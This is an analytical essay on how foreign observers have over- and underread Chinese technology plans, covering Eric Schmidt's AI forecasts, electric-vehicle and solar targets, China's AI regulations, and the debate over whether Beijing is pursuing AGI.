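| 2025 | Some technologies and applications world-leading | "Better than us" | Chinese models close behind, with a lead in some fields |
| 2030 | World-leading overall | Dominant in AI industries | Not yet known |

Schmidt paraphrased the first goal fairly. He changed the second goal the most. A country can lead in some applications, such as face recognition, while its rivals are better at most others. He also presented a list of goals as a forecast. In the same conversation, he gave his own, slower estimate that the American lead would last about five more years.

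Garvey read the plan as strongly as Schmidt did. Garvey had just shown how Americans exaggerated the Japanese threat, but wrote in 2018 that China's plan explicitly aimed at "world domination" in AI by 2030, through massive investment in research. The State Council did not use that phrase or specify a sum of money.

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and its members chose Schmidt as chair. In their final report, in March 2021, they warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, a much later date than the 2025 in Schmidt's speech. They recommended doubling civilian AI research funding each year until it reached 32 billion dollars in 2026, and tightening limits on China's access to chipmaking equipment. The speech was only one influence on Washington, which was already worried about Chinese technology, as the dispute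 over Made in China 2025 shows. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while chairing the commission.

China's progress since 2017 supports the direction of Schmidt's forecast. Stanford University's AI Index reported that, on a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 9 per cent in January 2024 and by less than 2 per cent in February 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American investors in January 2025 with a cheap model that could reason about as well as expensive American ones. A reader who had dismissed the 2017 plan as propaganda would have badly misjudged where Chinese AI was heading.

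Schmidt's timetable was wrong. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that no Chinese laboratory could match. In May 2024 Schmidt put the American lead at two or three years, although by that December he thought China had closed much of the gap remarkably quickly. At the end of 2026 American companies still make the strongest models, and the best Chinese ones trail them by some months. China therefore came close to catching up about five years after Schmidt's date and has not reached his second stage.

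A defender of Schmidt could reply that his warning helped prevent what it predicted. From October 2022 the United States restricted China's purchases of advanced chips, which probably slowed Chinese laboratories. The restrictions may explain part of the shortfall in 2025, but they cannot explain the one in 2020, before they began.

The evidence available in November 2017 supported calling China a strong challenger, but not setting a date for its victory. In the opening part of the plan, the State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan also had no budget, and Creemers had already published his Santa Claus comparison. In March 2018, before Congress created the commission, the Oxford researcher Jeffrey Ding scored countries on hardware, data, research and companies, giving China 17 points out of 100 and the United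 States 33.

### Why the alarms spread

Each alarm began when someone treated a stated goal as a fact. The CIA treated a Party promise as a decision, and Schmidt answered possible doubts by pointing out that the Chinese government had stated the goal. But a published goal does not necessarily show what a government has decided to do, let alone what it can do.

Those who spread an alarm often stood to gain from it. Feigenbaum needed money for AI research, Ford's task force existed to study Soviet cybernetics, and news organisations had a frightening story about a score for every citizen. Having a motive doesn't make someone wrong, though. McCarthy and Simon were also AI researchers, and each argued against an alarm that could have brought their field more funding. A source's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, and these claims were not difficult to check.

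Checking spending would have helped most with Japan, where the yearly budget was much too small for a plan to dominate the world economy. It would also have caught the inflated figures for Chinese AI spending. For the Soviet network, the number of computers was a better guide than the budget. For social credit, it was more useful to check which body could punish someone and under which law, because a blacklist is cheap to run and can do great harm.

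The hardest mistake to correct from abroad is treating a rival government as a single actor. In 1962, American officials pictured one Soviet strategy, while in Moscow the economists, the army and the ministries were obstructing each other. American books portrayed MITI as all-powerful, but it had to negotiate the Fifth Generation budget with Japan's finance ministry every year. China's courts, central bank, planning agency and cities each had a different idea of social credit. The same assumption appears in some claims about a secret Chinese programme to build AGI. Such divisions don't always stop a plan, since leaders sometimes overcome them, as China's did with the chip fund.

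Historians remember these four cases because the alarm was excessive, so the cases can't show how often alarm is justified. Garvey (2020), in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, draws lessons from the Japanese project for the present rivalry between the United States and China, but the comparison has limits. Japan was an American ally with a small research project and no plan to sell its results, whereas China is a military rival with many strong AI companies, and some of its industrial plans have produced world leaders. But McCarthy's method works for both countries. He picked the hardest goal in the plan, went to the institute responsible and asked who was working on it.

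## Which foreign plans were underread?

Underreading a plan means inferring less commitment from it than the evidence at the time supported. Any successful plan can easily be called underread in hindsight, so a fair charge needs a surviving record of someone dismissing or ignoring the plan before the result was known. By that test, foreigners underread China's plans for electric vehicles. There is no good evidence that they underread its solar targets, and the regulatory goals in its 2017 AI plan are a borderline case.

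### Four targets for electric vehicles

Chinese planners use the term "new energy vehicles" for battery-electric, plug-in hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles. In 2009 the government aimed to produce 500,000 electric vehicles by 2011, according to the Harvard Belfer Center's 2014 policy brief *Electric Vehicles in China*. The State Council's next two plans, compared in ICCT's *China's New Energy Vehicle Industrial Development Plan for 2021 to 2035* (2021), set targets for 2015, 2020 and 2025.

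| Set in | Target | Position at the deadline | Passed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 500,000 vehicles by 2011 | 3,181 sold in 2011 | 2016 |
| 2012 | 500,000 vehicles in total by 2015 | 450,000 produced | 2016 |
| 2012 | 5 million vehicles in total by 2020 | 4.92 million on the road | 2020 |
| 2020 | About 20% of new vehicle sales by 2025 | 47.9% | 2022 |

The 450,000 figure comes from a Chinese review article, *The Summary of Chinese NEV's Development During The 12th Five-Year*, which describes the result as "basically achieving" the goal. At the 2015 production rate, the missing 50,000 would have taken about seven weeks to make. The 4.92 million figure excludes scrapped vehicles, and ICCT's *How China put nearly 5 million new energy vehicles on the road* counts the 5 million target as met.

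China met its 2025 target for new energy vehicles three years early. They made up 13.5 per cent of sales in 2021 and 25.6 per cent in 2022, according to Xinhua's *China's NEV sales nearly double in 2022* (2023). The International Energy Agency (IEA) noted that China also wanted 40 per cent nationally by 2030, a level that sales passed in 2024. China Daily (2026) reported a share of 47.9 per cent for 2025, including exports. The share within China was 50.8 per cent. The overall share reached 64.3 per cent in October 2026 and was 54.8 per cent for the first ten months of that year, according to Xinhua's *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026).

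### From hype to dismissal

Foreigners at first expected too much of China's electric cars. In 2010 the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman predicted that Americans would soon be importing electric cars from China as they imported oil from Saudi Arabia. An article carried by the American radio station KUNC (2011) reported that almost everyone had assumed China would have half a million electric cars on the road by 2015, and asked how it would get there.

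After the sales figures came in, McKinsey's *Recharging China's electric-vehicle aspirations* (July 2012) called progress "disappointing". The research company Bloomberg New Energy Finance expected China to fall well short of both its 2015 and 2020 targets, according to Parking Network's *China's electric vehicle industry needs to raise its game on technology* (2012). Under a pilot scheme, 25 cities were each supposed to put 1,000 electric vehicles on the road, but only seven had done so by the end of 2012. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called this early record "dismal". Levi Tillemann, an American expert on electric cars, wrote in a 2015 book, excerpted by the bookseller AbeBooks, that the outlines of China's failure were "stark".

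These writers were right about the past, and the sceptics were narrowly right about 2015, but they wrongly assumed that the early results would continue. In about 2016, in *Driving the Future of Future Driving*, Gao and Zhou titled their account of the policy "A Failed Transition" and reported that China had missed its 2015 target by more than half, with about 220,000 vehicles on the road. But Chinese buyers had bought 331,100 in 2015 alone, nearly nineteen times the 17,600 sold in 2013, so the count was probably already out of date when Gao and Zhou used it.

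The doubts continued after sales jumped. The columnist John Tamny wrote *China Has Essentially Doomed Its Electric Car Industry* (2017). Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, was more careful. In CSIS's *China's Expensive Gamble on New-Energy Vehicles* (2018), he and Mingda Qiu thought growth forecasts might be exaggerated. Weeks after the State Council set the 20 per cent target, Kennedy judged the new enthusiasm "a bit premature" in CSIS's *The Coming NEV War?* (2020). He did not predict that China would miss the target, and he expected exports to cause trade disputes eventually.

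Some foreign readers did better. France Stratégie, a French government think tank, judged in about 2018 that China's ambition to lead the industry did "not seem to be unrealistic". Tillemann later changed his view, judging by the Quartz headline *Why one of America's top electric-vehicle experts changed his mind on China*.

### Which policies could outsiders see?

As with overreading, a wrong forecast proves little by itself. What the sceptics could know depended on the year.

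Purchase subsidies were public from the start. In 2009 the finance ministry chose 13 cities where private buyers of electric cars could get up to 60,000 yuan, and many cities matched the money. Together the two payments could cover 60 per cent of the price. A sceptic in 2012 could see that the subsidies existed but few people were buying the cars.

Gao and Zhou describe how Shanghai spared buyers of electric cars a fee of about 85,000 yuan for a number plate and a two-year wait. This exemption was worth more to a driver than the national subsidy. From 2015 Beijing exempted electric cars from its licence lottery and its limits on which days people could drive. These rules looked like traffic management, and a reader adding up the state's spending on electric cars would probably have missed them. Gao and Zhou noticed them but still put most weight on the disappointing sales and the shortage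 of chargers.

The government announced production credits in 2017. Carmakers had to earn them by making enough electric vehicles and improving fuel economy, or buy them from firms with a surplus. The scheme was voluntary in 2018 and compulsory from 2019 for all but the smallest producers, and officials said they would raise the minimum every year.

Kennedy found that Chinese and foreign carmakers read this rule differently. The Chinese firms seemed to treat the minimum as an order and expanded at once. Almost none of the foreign firms reached the 2018 level, because they saw the rule as a market scheme in which they could buy credits instead. Credits were cheap enough to make that tempting. Suppose, as a simplification, that each electric car earns one credit and a firm needs credits for 10 per cent of its output. A company making 1 million petrol cars would have to buy 100,000 credits,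 which at Kennedy's conservative value of 200 yuan each would cost 20 million yuan, or 20 yuan a car. That price gave firms little reason to change, but the yearly increases in the minimum were a much better guide to what officials wanted.

By 2017, a reader could find subsidies, licence privileges and a production rule that would tighten each year, all in force or announced. Scepticism had been reasonable in 2012, but by then it was unreasonable to call the industry doomed. Still, nobody could have predicted the full result from the policies alone. Mazzocco (2023), in testimony to a US congressional commission, argued that the timing was crucial because the support coincided with better batteries and growing acceptance among buyers. She added that many established carmakers had dismissed electric vehicles until recently, while their Chinese competitors saw a chance to get ahead.

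Governments also reacted late. Kennedy reported that China accounted for 1.7 per cent of world electric vehicle exports in 2019. In October 2026 China exported 606,000 new energy vehicles. The United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent in May 2024, and the European Commission announced provisional tariffs of up to 38.1 per cent a month later.

### Solar power and low targets

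China has usually beaten its solar targets easily. In 2016 it aimed for 110 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2020, and it passed that in 2017. In December 2020 Xi Jinping pledged more than 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power together by 2030, and China reached that total in July 2024.

In DigiChina's forum on the 15th Five-Year Plan, Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, calls Chinese clean-energy plans "under promise, over deliver" affairs. He reports that during the previous plan China added 55 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2021, 88 in 2022, 216 in 2023, 278 in 2024 and 315 in 2025, about 950 gigawatts in total. Chinese factories can now make roughly 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year.

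Such a target is closer to a minimum that officials are confident of reaching, so a reader who treats it as a forecast will guess far too low. But a low target can also mean that little will change. Wallace calls the new plan disappointing because, as he reads it, clean electricity would keep meeting new demand but displace little or no coal. He is unsure why the planners were so cautious, but mentions the power shortages of 2021 and the political difficulty of laying off miners and closing coal companies that pay taxes. Beating a solar target does nothing to remove those obstacles, so the record on solar panels is a poor reason to expect coal use to fall faster than the plan implies.

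None of this proves that foreigners underread the solar plans. In 2018 Kennedy and Qiu used solar as a warning about electric vehicles, describing a boom and bust that drove foreign manufacturers out of business and may have locked the world into an inferior kind of panel. They criticised the harm done by China's expansion but did not doubt that it had happened.

### The legal goals in the 2017 AI plan

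Each of the three steps in China's 2017 AI plan includes a goal for regulation. In DigiChina's translation, the State Council wanted to begin establishing ethical norms and regulations "in some areas" by 2020. By 2025 it wanted the "initial establishment" of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms, and the ability to assess and control AI's security risks. By 2030 it wanted more comprehensive laws.

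An expert committee under the science ministry published principles for AI governance in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then issued several binding rules, most of them jointly with other ministries.

| Subject | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Services able to sway public opinion register their algorithms; users can turn off personalised recommendations |
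| Synthetic media, such as deepfakes | January 2023 | Providers label content that could mislead the public and verify users' identities |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Providers use lawful training data; public services able to sway opinion undergo a security assessment |
| Labelling | September 2025 | AI-generated content carries visible labels and hidden marks in the file |

Whether this meets the 2025 goal depends on how strictly one reads "laws and regulations". In China the legislature passes laws and the State Council issues regulations, while ministries issue rules that rank below both. All four items in the table are ministry rules. The legislature added a passage on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but China still had no comprehensive AI law at the end of that year. The word "initial" makes the goal easy to meet, and the security assessments closely match the State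 Council's wording, so it is fair to say China met the goal.

China's 2017 AI plan was a better guide to the result than to the process. In the 2017 collection by Creemers and colleagues, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster noted that the science bureaucracy was supposed to drive the legal work, but its rival, the internet regulator, wrote most of the rules. Nobody in 2017 could have planned the generative AI rules in detail either, because ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022.

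Triolo and Webster noticed the plan's legal goals. They called its attention to law and ethics "uncommonly foresighted" and urged the United States and Europe to develop approaches that reflected their own values. But in the same collection, Creemers complained that foreign observers had emphasised AI's role in modernising China's military, which was only one goal among others. Eric Schmidt's three-step summary that November also left out the law, though he was speaking about competition.

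The best evidence of wider neglect is more recent. In DigiChina's 2026 forum, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes as misleading the conventional view that subsidies drive Chinese technology and law is largely irrelevant. She says regulators often let a technology spread and step in when a specific risk becomes visible, which fits the piecemeal rules above. For driverless cars, however, they acted first, setting up test zones and writing rules on liability and insurance, and robotaxis now run in more than 20 Chinese cities. But Zhang is describing other people's opinion years later, and people who skip a passage rarely leave a record of it, so the charge of inattention here remains plausible but unproven.

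### How readers come to expect too little

The legal goals are easy to miss because in each step they come last, after the yuan figures. Readers also skipped dull passages in the electric vehicle plans. Gao and Zhou wrote that China had no concrete performance targets for key components and recommended copying the American ones. But the State Council's 2012 plan had several, including that batteries store more than 150 watt-hours per kilogram and cost less than 2 yuan per watt-hour by 2015, with further targets for 2020. A reader who had found them would have known that officials wanted better cars as well as more buyers.

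Early failure misled people because they mistook a missed deadline for the end of a policy. SAE International's *China Adjusts Its EV Strategy, Maintains Large Goals* (2012) drew a better conclusion from the same sales figures, observing that China had missed its goals but that the government seemed "entirely unfazed" and was pushing back timelines and changing technical plans. A government that stops mentioning a target after missing it, or stops funding it, has probably given up. China's leaders did neither, and the State Council's 2012 plan set a 2020 target ten times as large.

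Waste is harder to interpret. Kennedy and Qiu calculated that government spending from 2009 to 2017 equalled more than 42 per cent of the value of all new energy vehicle sales, and concluded that the state had substituted for a market instead of starting one. In 2020 there were 119 producers, far too many for most to make money. This was good evidence of inefficiency, but the losses went partly into factories, battery research and experienced engineers that surviving firms could use, and some waste is normal when Chinese officials carry out a broad plan.

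Kennedy's later work separates the two questions. CSIS's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024) puts total support from 2009 to 2023 at 230.9 billion dollars and finds about 200 producers, very few of them profitable. It also finds that Chinese firms had moved ahead in electric vehicles and that support had fallen to 11.4 per cent of sales. The market share kept rising after Beijing ended its purchase rebate in 2023, but buyers still paid no sales tax, so the industry still relied partly on state support.

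### Does hindsight pick the winners?

Electric cars are a famous case because China succeeded. If foreign commentators dismissed 20 Chinese targets and officials met only four, the commentators were right about 16, but a list of well-known underreadings would include only the other four. Readers who dismissed the targets for some Made in China 2025 sectors, such as commercial aircraft and high-end machine tools, would have been largely right. Famous cases like electric cars therefore cannot show that foreigners underread Chinese plans more often than they overread them.

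A fair sample would start from a list of targets drawn up in advance, such as the 2015 expert roadmap for Made in China 2025. Researchers would collect what foreigners, including optimists such as France Stratégie, wrote about each sector over the next two or three years. Raters who did not know the results would compare each comment with the budgets, rules and purchases on record at the time.

The raters would have to judge commitment separately from success. For example, China's leaders kept funding advanced chips, although Chinese firms still trail at the cutting edge. Someone who predicted in 2015 that China would not catch up by 2025 was right about the technology, but underread the plan if they also said Beijing was not serious.

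## Can a published plan show intent? The dispute over AGI in China

By 2017, anyone who doubted that China was serious about electric cars could check its subsidies, licence rules and production quotas. There is much less evidence on whether China is trying to build AGI (AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks), and much of the dispute is about how to read one Chinese term.

The answer matters for policy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. If he was right, American delay could be dangerous, but if he was wrong, a crash programme might start a race that did not yet exist. In a 2025 forum on DigiChina, Paul Triolo wrote that Chinese leaders increasingly believed the United States meant to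 use AGI to gain a decisive advantage over them. But the commission can only advise, so a Chinese official who took its recommendation as American policy would also be reading too much into it.

### Cheap and costly signals

Governments can often publish the same statement about a technology whether or not they are building it. Political scientists call such statements cheap talk. A signal is better evidence of intent when sending it requires more than a bluffing government would commit.

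*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, describes two ways for a leader to make a signal costly. Leaders can sink costs, which means spending something they can't get back whatever happens next, as when a government moves troops to a border. They can also tie their own hands with a public promise that voters or allies will punish them for breaking. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, applies the idea to AI and uses two further categories. Instalment costs fall due over several years, as when a company agrees to pay for yearly outside inspections. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can earn them back later, depending on what it does. For example, a specialised data centre might pay off only if its owner goes on to train large models.

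Fearon's theory is about governments that want others to believe them. Beijing has little reason to convince Washington that it is racing to AGI, and may have reason to hide such a race. His reasoning still helps if the observer asks which actions would be too damaging for a racing government to take. Turning away good foreign chips, for example, does far more harm to a government in a hurry than to one with time to spare.

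Observers also watch different signals. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied on their own theories of the adversary and on vivid impressions, including those from personal meetings. Intelligence agencies mostly looked at military strength. A similar split could arise over AGI, where a politician might remember that Xi Jinping met the founder of DeepSeek while an analyst counts chips, and both could be confident in judgments based on different evidence.

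### How much should one sentence count?

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing runs a state-led crash programme to build AGI before the United States does. That is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that officials would publish a certain sentence about general AI 60 per cent of the time if the programme existed and 40 per cent of the time if it didn't. The sentence is 1.5 times as likely if the programme exists, so seeing it published raises the odds to 0.375, a probability of about 27 per cent (0.375 ÷ 1.375).

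Suppose the state moved most of the country's best AI chips to one guarded site, and that this was ten times as likely if a programme existed as if it did not. The odds of a programme would rise to 2.5, a probability of 71 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why analysts can learn more from one expensive action than from a suggestive phrase.

| Belief before | After evidence 1.5 times likelier with a programme | After evidence 10 times likelier with a programme |
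|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 17% |
| 20% | 27% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% | 91% |

Two readers can agree on how strongly a sentence in a plan suggests a programme and still reach very different conclusions, because they began with different views of how likely the programme was. A reader who already thought it 50% likely will hardly notice that the sentence added only ten percentage points.

Multiplying the odds is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If three provinces use the phrase and a reader counts each as separate evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and a probability of 20 per cent becomes 46 per cent. But some provinces probably copied their AI plans from the central text. If all three did, the probability should still be close to 27 per cent.

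### What does 通用人工智能 mean?

The disputed term is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". 通用 means "general" or "for general use", and its usual opposite is 专用, "for a special purpose". The term can therefore mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that translates, writes code and answers questions.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET consider it settled that the Chinese term means AGI. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, they traced the Chinese term to the researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because people might misunderstand "GAI". Hannas and Chang's team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers used the Chinese and English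 terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese characters.

CSET's own translators have taken the other side. In a note to their English version of Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, they explain that Chinese writers who use the term "general AI" usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human thinking. That doesn't fit the interview well, because Zhu, who founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, describes something well beyond a versatile chatbot. He says general AI must be able to do an unlimited range of tasks, find tasks for itself and make decisions from its own values.

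These accounts are easier to reconcile if researchers and officials use the term differently. Wang and Zhu were naming a scientific goal. Officials and state newspapers have tended to define the term by contrast with narrow systems. In 2023 a People's Daily article said that specialised AI completes particular tasks, while general AI can combine text, images and speech, and can apply what it knows to new problems. The article also called general AI "strong AI" and compared its reasoning to a human's, so even this explanation doesn't exclude AGI. According to a footnote by Heide in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the state-run Economic Daily gave a third definition, "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability".

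Chinese writers can make clear that they mean AGI by writing "AGI" in Latin letters, as DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng did when he called it his company's destination. But formal government documents tend to avoid foreign abbreviations, so the absence of those letters from a plan is weak evidence that it does not refer to AGI.

### The term in official documents

| Date | Document | Use of 通用人工智能 |
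|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 2017 AI plan | One passing reference, to mathematical models and theories |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | Officials should "attach importance" to its development |
| May 2023 | Beijing city's measures | In the title and throughout |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | None |
| August 2025 | AI Plus | None |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | One phrase, on exploring paths towards it |
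| March 2026 | Government Work Report | None |

The 2023 meeting was the first time the Politburo had promoted general AI in a public summary. Its members also asked for an "innovation ecosystem" and attention to risks. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, so by "general AI" they may have meant only large language models. Heide describes the measures that followed in the city of Beijing as a clear move towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were building. City officials called the need for computing power "urgent", arranged for Alibaba's cloud company and a local supercomputing centre to supply it, and wanted research on aligning AI with human intentions. Whichever translation is best, money and computing power went to the developers of large models.

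Other officials responded on a smaller scale. The industry ministry listed the term AGI as a focus for a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects aimed for data centres of just 1,024 AI chips by 2025. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* points out that companies in the United States were building clusters of 100,000. A ministry that believed AGI was close would probably have asked for larger data centres.

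Xi's study session in April 2025 was entirely about AI, so the term AGI was more likely to come up there than on most occasions. Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), reports that he called for breakthroughs in basic theory, self-reliance in chips and a strong orientation towards applications. In DigiChina's forum on the session, Helen Toner observed that the account mentioned neither AGI nor generative AI nor language models. Chinese regulators were already writing rules for generative AI, so a topic's absence from such an account doesn't mean that officials are ignoring it.

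Contributors to a DigiChina forum disagreed about the phrase in the current Five-Year Plan. Triolo took it as support for exploring artificial general intelligence. Johanna Costigan, one of the forum's editors, translated it as exploring "development pathways toward general-purpose AI" and thought officials considered it a worthwhile long-term subject for research, since they put it in the five-year plan but left it out of the yearly one. The choice of translation matters less than the verb "explore", which commits nobody to more than a study or a trial. The phrase should barely change a reader's estimate of whether China has a crash programme, because a government with one might publish the phrase as cover, and a government without one might well include it in a plan that refers to AI so often.

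### The case that the state is pursuing AGI

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Matthew Johnson, 2025) makes the boldest claim. It argues that Beijing is pursuing two aims together, breakthroughs in general models and the spread of AI through the economy, and that each helps the other. In his account, widespread use brings in money and public support, and frontier research gives China a technology that foreigners cannot withhold. On this view, AI Plus doesn't prove that the leadership doesn't care about AGI.

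His best evidence is institutional. The science and education ministries and Beijing's city government backed Zhu's institute in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024, and in April 2025 Shanghai officials issued a programme covering embodied, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence. Staff and laboratories cost money, so they are stronger evidence of intent than a phrase in a plan.

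Johnson's reading of the texts is much weaker. None of the lines he quotes from AI Plus contains 通用人工智能. He treats the term's appearance in the 2017 plan as evidence of the goal, then writes that policy of that period stopped short of naming AGI. He says that a 2018 speech by Xi "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". If using the term and omitting it both support the conclusion, the wording isn't really evidence for it. He also relies on a 2025 industry ministry meeting about 通用大模型, "general large models". The ministry paired them with industry-specific models, the same contrast People's Daily drew, so the meeting favours the general-purpose reading.

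Evidence beyond the leadership's favourite phrases also supports Hannas and Chang's argument. CSET researchers wrote that China has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI", and that it backs several routes at once, including large models, brain-inspired AI, links between brains and computers, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots and other machines. According to a separate CSET study, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI" in Wuhan in May 2021. In another study, CSET researchers examined published papers and concluded that China's claims to be working towards general AI were genuine.

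Searching for enormous data centres could miss an AGI programme. Zhu, for example, rejects the idea that general AI is just big data, big compute and large models. A government following his advice could pursue AGI without any of the signs that Americans expect.

Still, a government can fund AGI research without racing to build AGI. Governments support work on fusion power, cures for dementia and many other things they don't expect within a few years. Hannas and Chang have good evidence that the Chinese state wants AGI research to happen, but much less evidence that the leadership has put it ahead of other goals.

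### The case that Beijing is not racing

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to reach AGI. He argued that the story of a race served Western companies, which could use it to seek lighter regulation and more support. As with the alarm over Japan, the story's usefulness to companies doesn't make it false.

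In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution puts most weight on what Chinese officials have done. He proposes three tests. A government sprinting to AGI would have let in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get, but Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. It would have gathered computing power in one place, but Alibaba, Tencent and others still ran their own data centres. It would also have kept its best models secret, but Beijing was encouraging companies to release theirs for anyone to download.

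The chip test is probably the strongest, because limiting chip imports hurts a government racing to AGI more than it hurts any other kind of government. But it is evidence only against a short race. A government that expected AGI in 15 years might accept worse chips now to be free of American suppliers later.

Chan also explains why Chinese officials might not share the American sense of urgency. They set dates for the spread of AI, not for sudden leaps in its abilities, and treat it as a general technology like electricity, which had no single winner. Chinese technologists often assume that they can catch up quickly even if an American company makes an advance first. At a Beijing summit in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI, cited electric vehicles as a case where Chinese teams copied a proven idea and improved on it.

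A shortage of chips complicates this evidence, because a government that lacks the chips to race looks much like one that doesn't want to. Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest about 53 billion dollars in AI over three years, while America's four largest cloud companies planned to invest 650 billion in 2026 alone. In *An anon asks the question*, a ChinaTalk piece written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, the believer says China would build giant clusters if it had the chips. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small sites that often stood idle. This is a fair point against the existence of a crash programme, which would have had first claim on those chips.

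Chinese companies are more openly ambitious about AGI than the state. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described a path through AGI to artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that surpass humans and improve themselves. Companies can race without a state programme, as in the United States, where they pay for most of the work. In 2025 Costigan judged that Chinese policymakers were "tacitly supportive" of AGI as long as it was useful and had basic safety mechanisms. If so, the absence of a state-led race is weak evidence of whether a Chinese company will develop AGI.

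### What the armed forces may be thinking

Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector, where a secret programme might well be. A full-page article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, gives a small view of that sector. Two scholars at the National Defence University wrote it, and it was published in January 2025. One of them, Hu Xiaofeng, was a major general who had designed the armed forces' first large computer war-gaming system.

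In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), Rong and Hu gave the Chinese term for AGI once, then used the English letters. They described AGI as intelligence equal to that of humans and argued that its disruptive effects went well beyond improving existing weapons. They warned that AGI might make striking first the best form of defence and that people might lose control of it, and urged readers to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary with AGI.

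The article shows that some senior people in China think about AGI in the American sense, but it is poor evidence of a programme to build it. Military professors write about future weapons whether or not anyone is building them, and these two spent as much effort on the dangers as on the advantages. The person who translated the article for the forum LessWrong found no visible follow-up, and reports that Chinese military writing moved on to practical topics such as using DeepSeek's models and buying equipment.

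### New evidence from 2026

Chan wrote in February 2026. Since then, some of the facts that his argument depended on have started to shift.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a July report on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its value rests partly on the expectation of state support. A year earlier, the researcher Kristy Loke had cited the government's refusal to put key resources behind chosen AGI companies as a sign that it wasn't racing to build AGI. State ownership of a laboratory that openly aims for AGI is some evidence of intent because it commits money, but the state may have other reasons for it. Central and local governments are seeking shares in many start-ups, and DeepSeek is also valuable as a source of national pride and cheap software.

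Secrecy has also changed a little. In July Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models. Laboratory leaders at the conference said they had felt no pressure to stop releasing theirs, and Graylin could not tell whether they were uninformed, whether officials disagreed among themselves or whether the plan was narrower than it sounded. In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and gives open-source exports simpler licensing. The proposal is a small step in the direction Chan said would be worth noticing, but it falls far short of ending open releases.

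Chinese leaders have also begun to discuss the risks of very powerful AI. In his speech at the Shanghai conference, Xi referred to "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's forum on the speech, says this was his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. In November the Party journal Qiushi warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet (jacquesthibs 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Meanwhile, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

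This weakens one of Chan's explanations, that Chinese officials don't think in terms of sudden, transforming leaps. It doesn't show what officials intend to do about such leaps. A government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously might race to cause one or try harder to prevent it. The Qiushi article calls for neither a sprint nor a slowdown. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, still described China in September as "obsessed with state control and adoption".

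The meaning of the disputed term may matter less than it did. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", and see it as one long-term goal among several. In 2017 general-purpose AI was far from human level. Now that general models can do a day or more of a programmer's work, a ministry that funds better general-purpose AI is also funding much of what an AGI programme would need.

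### Why silence is weak evidence

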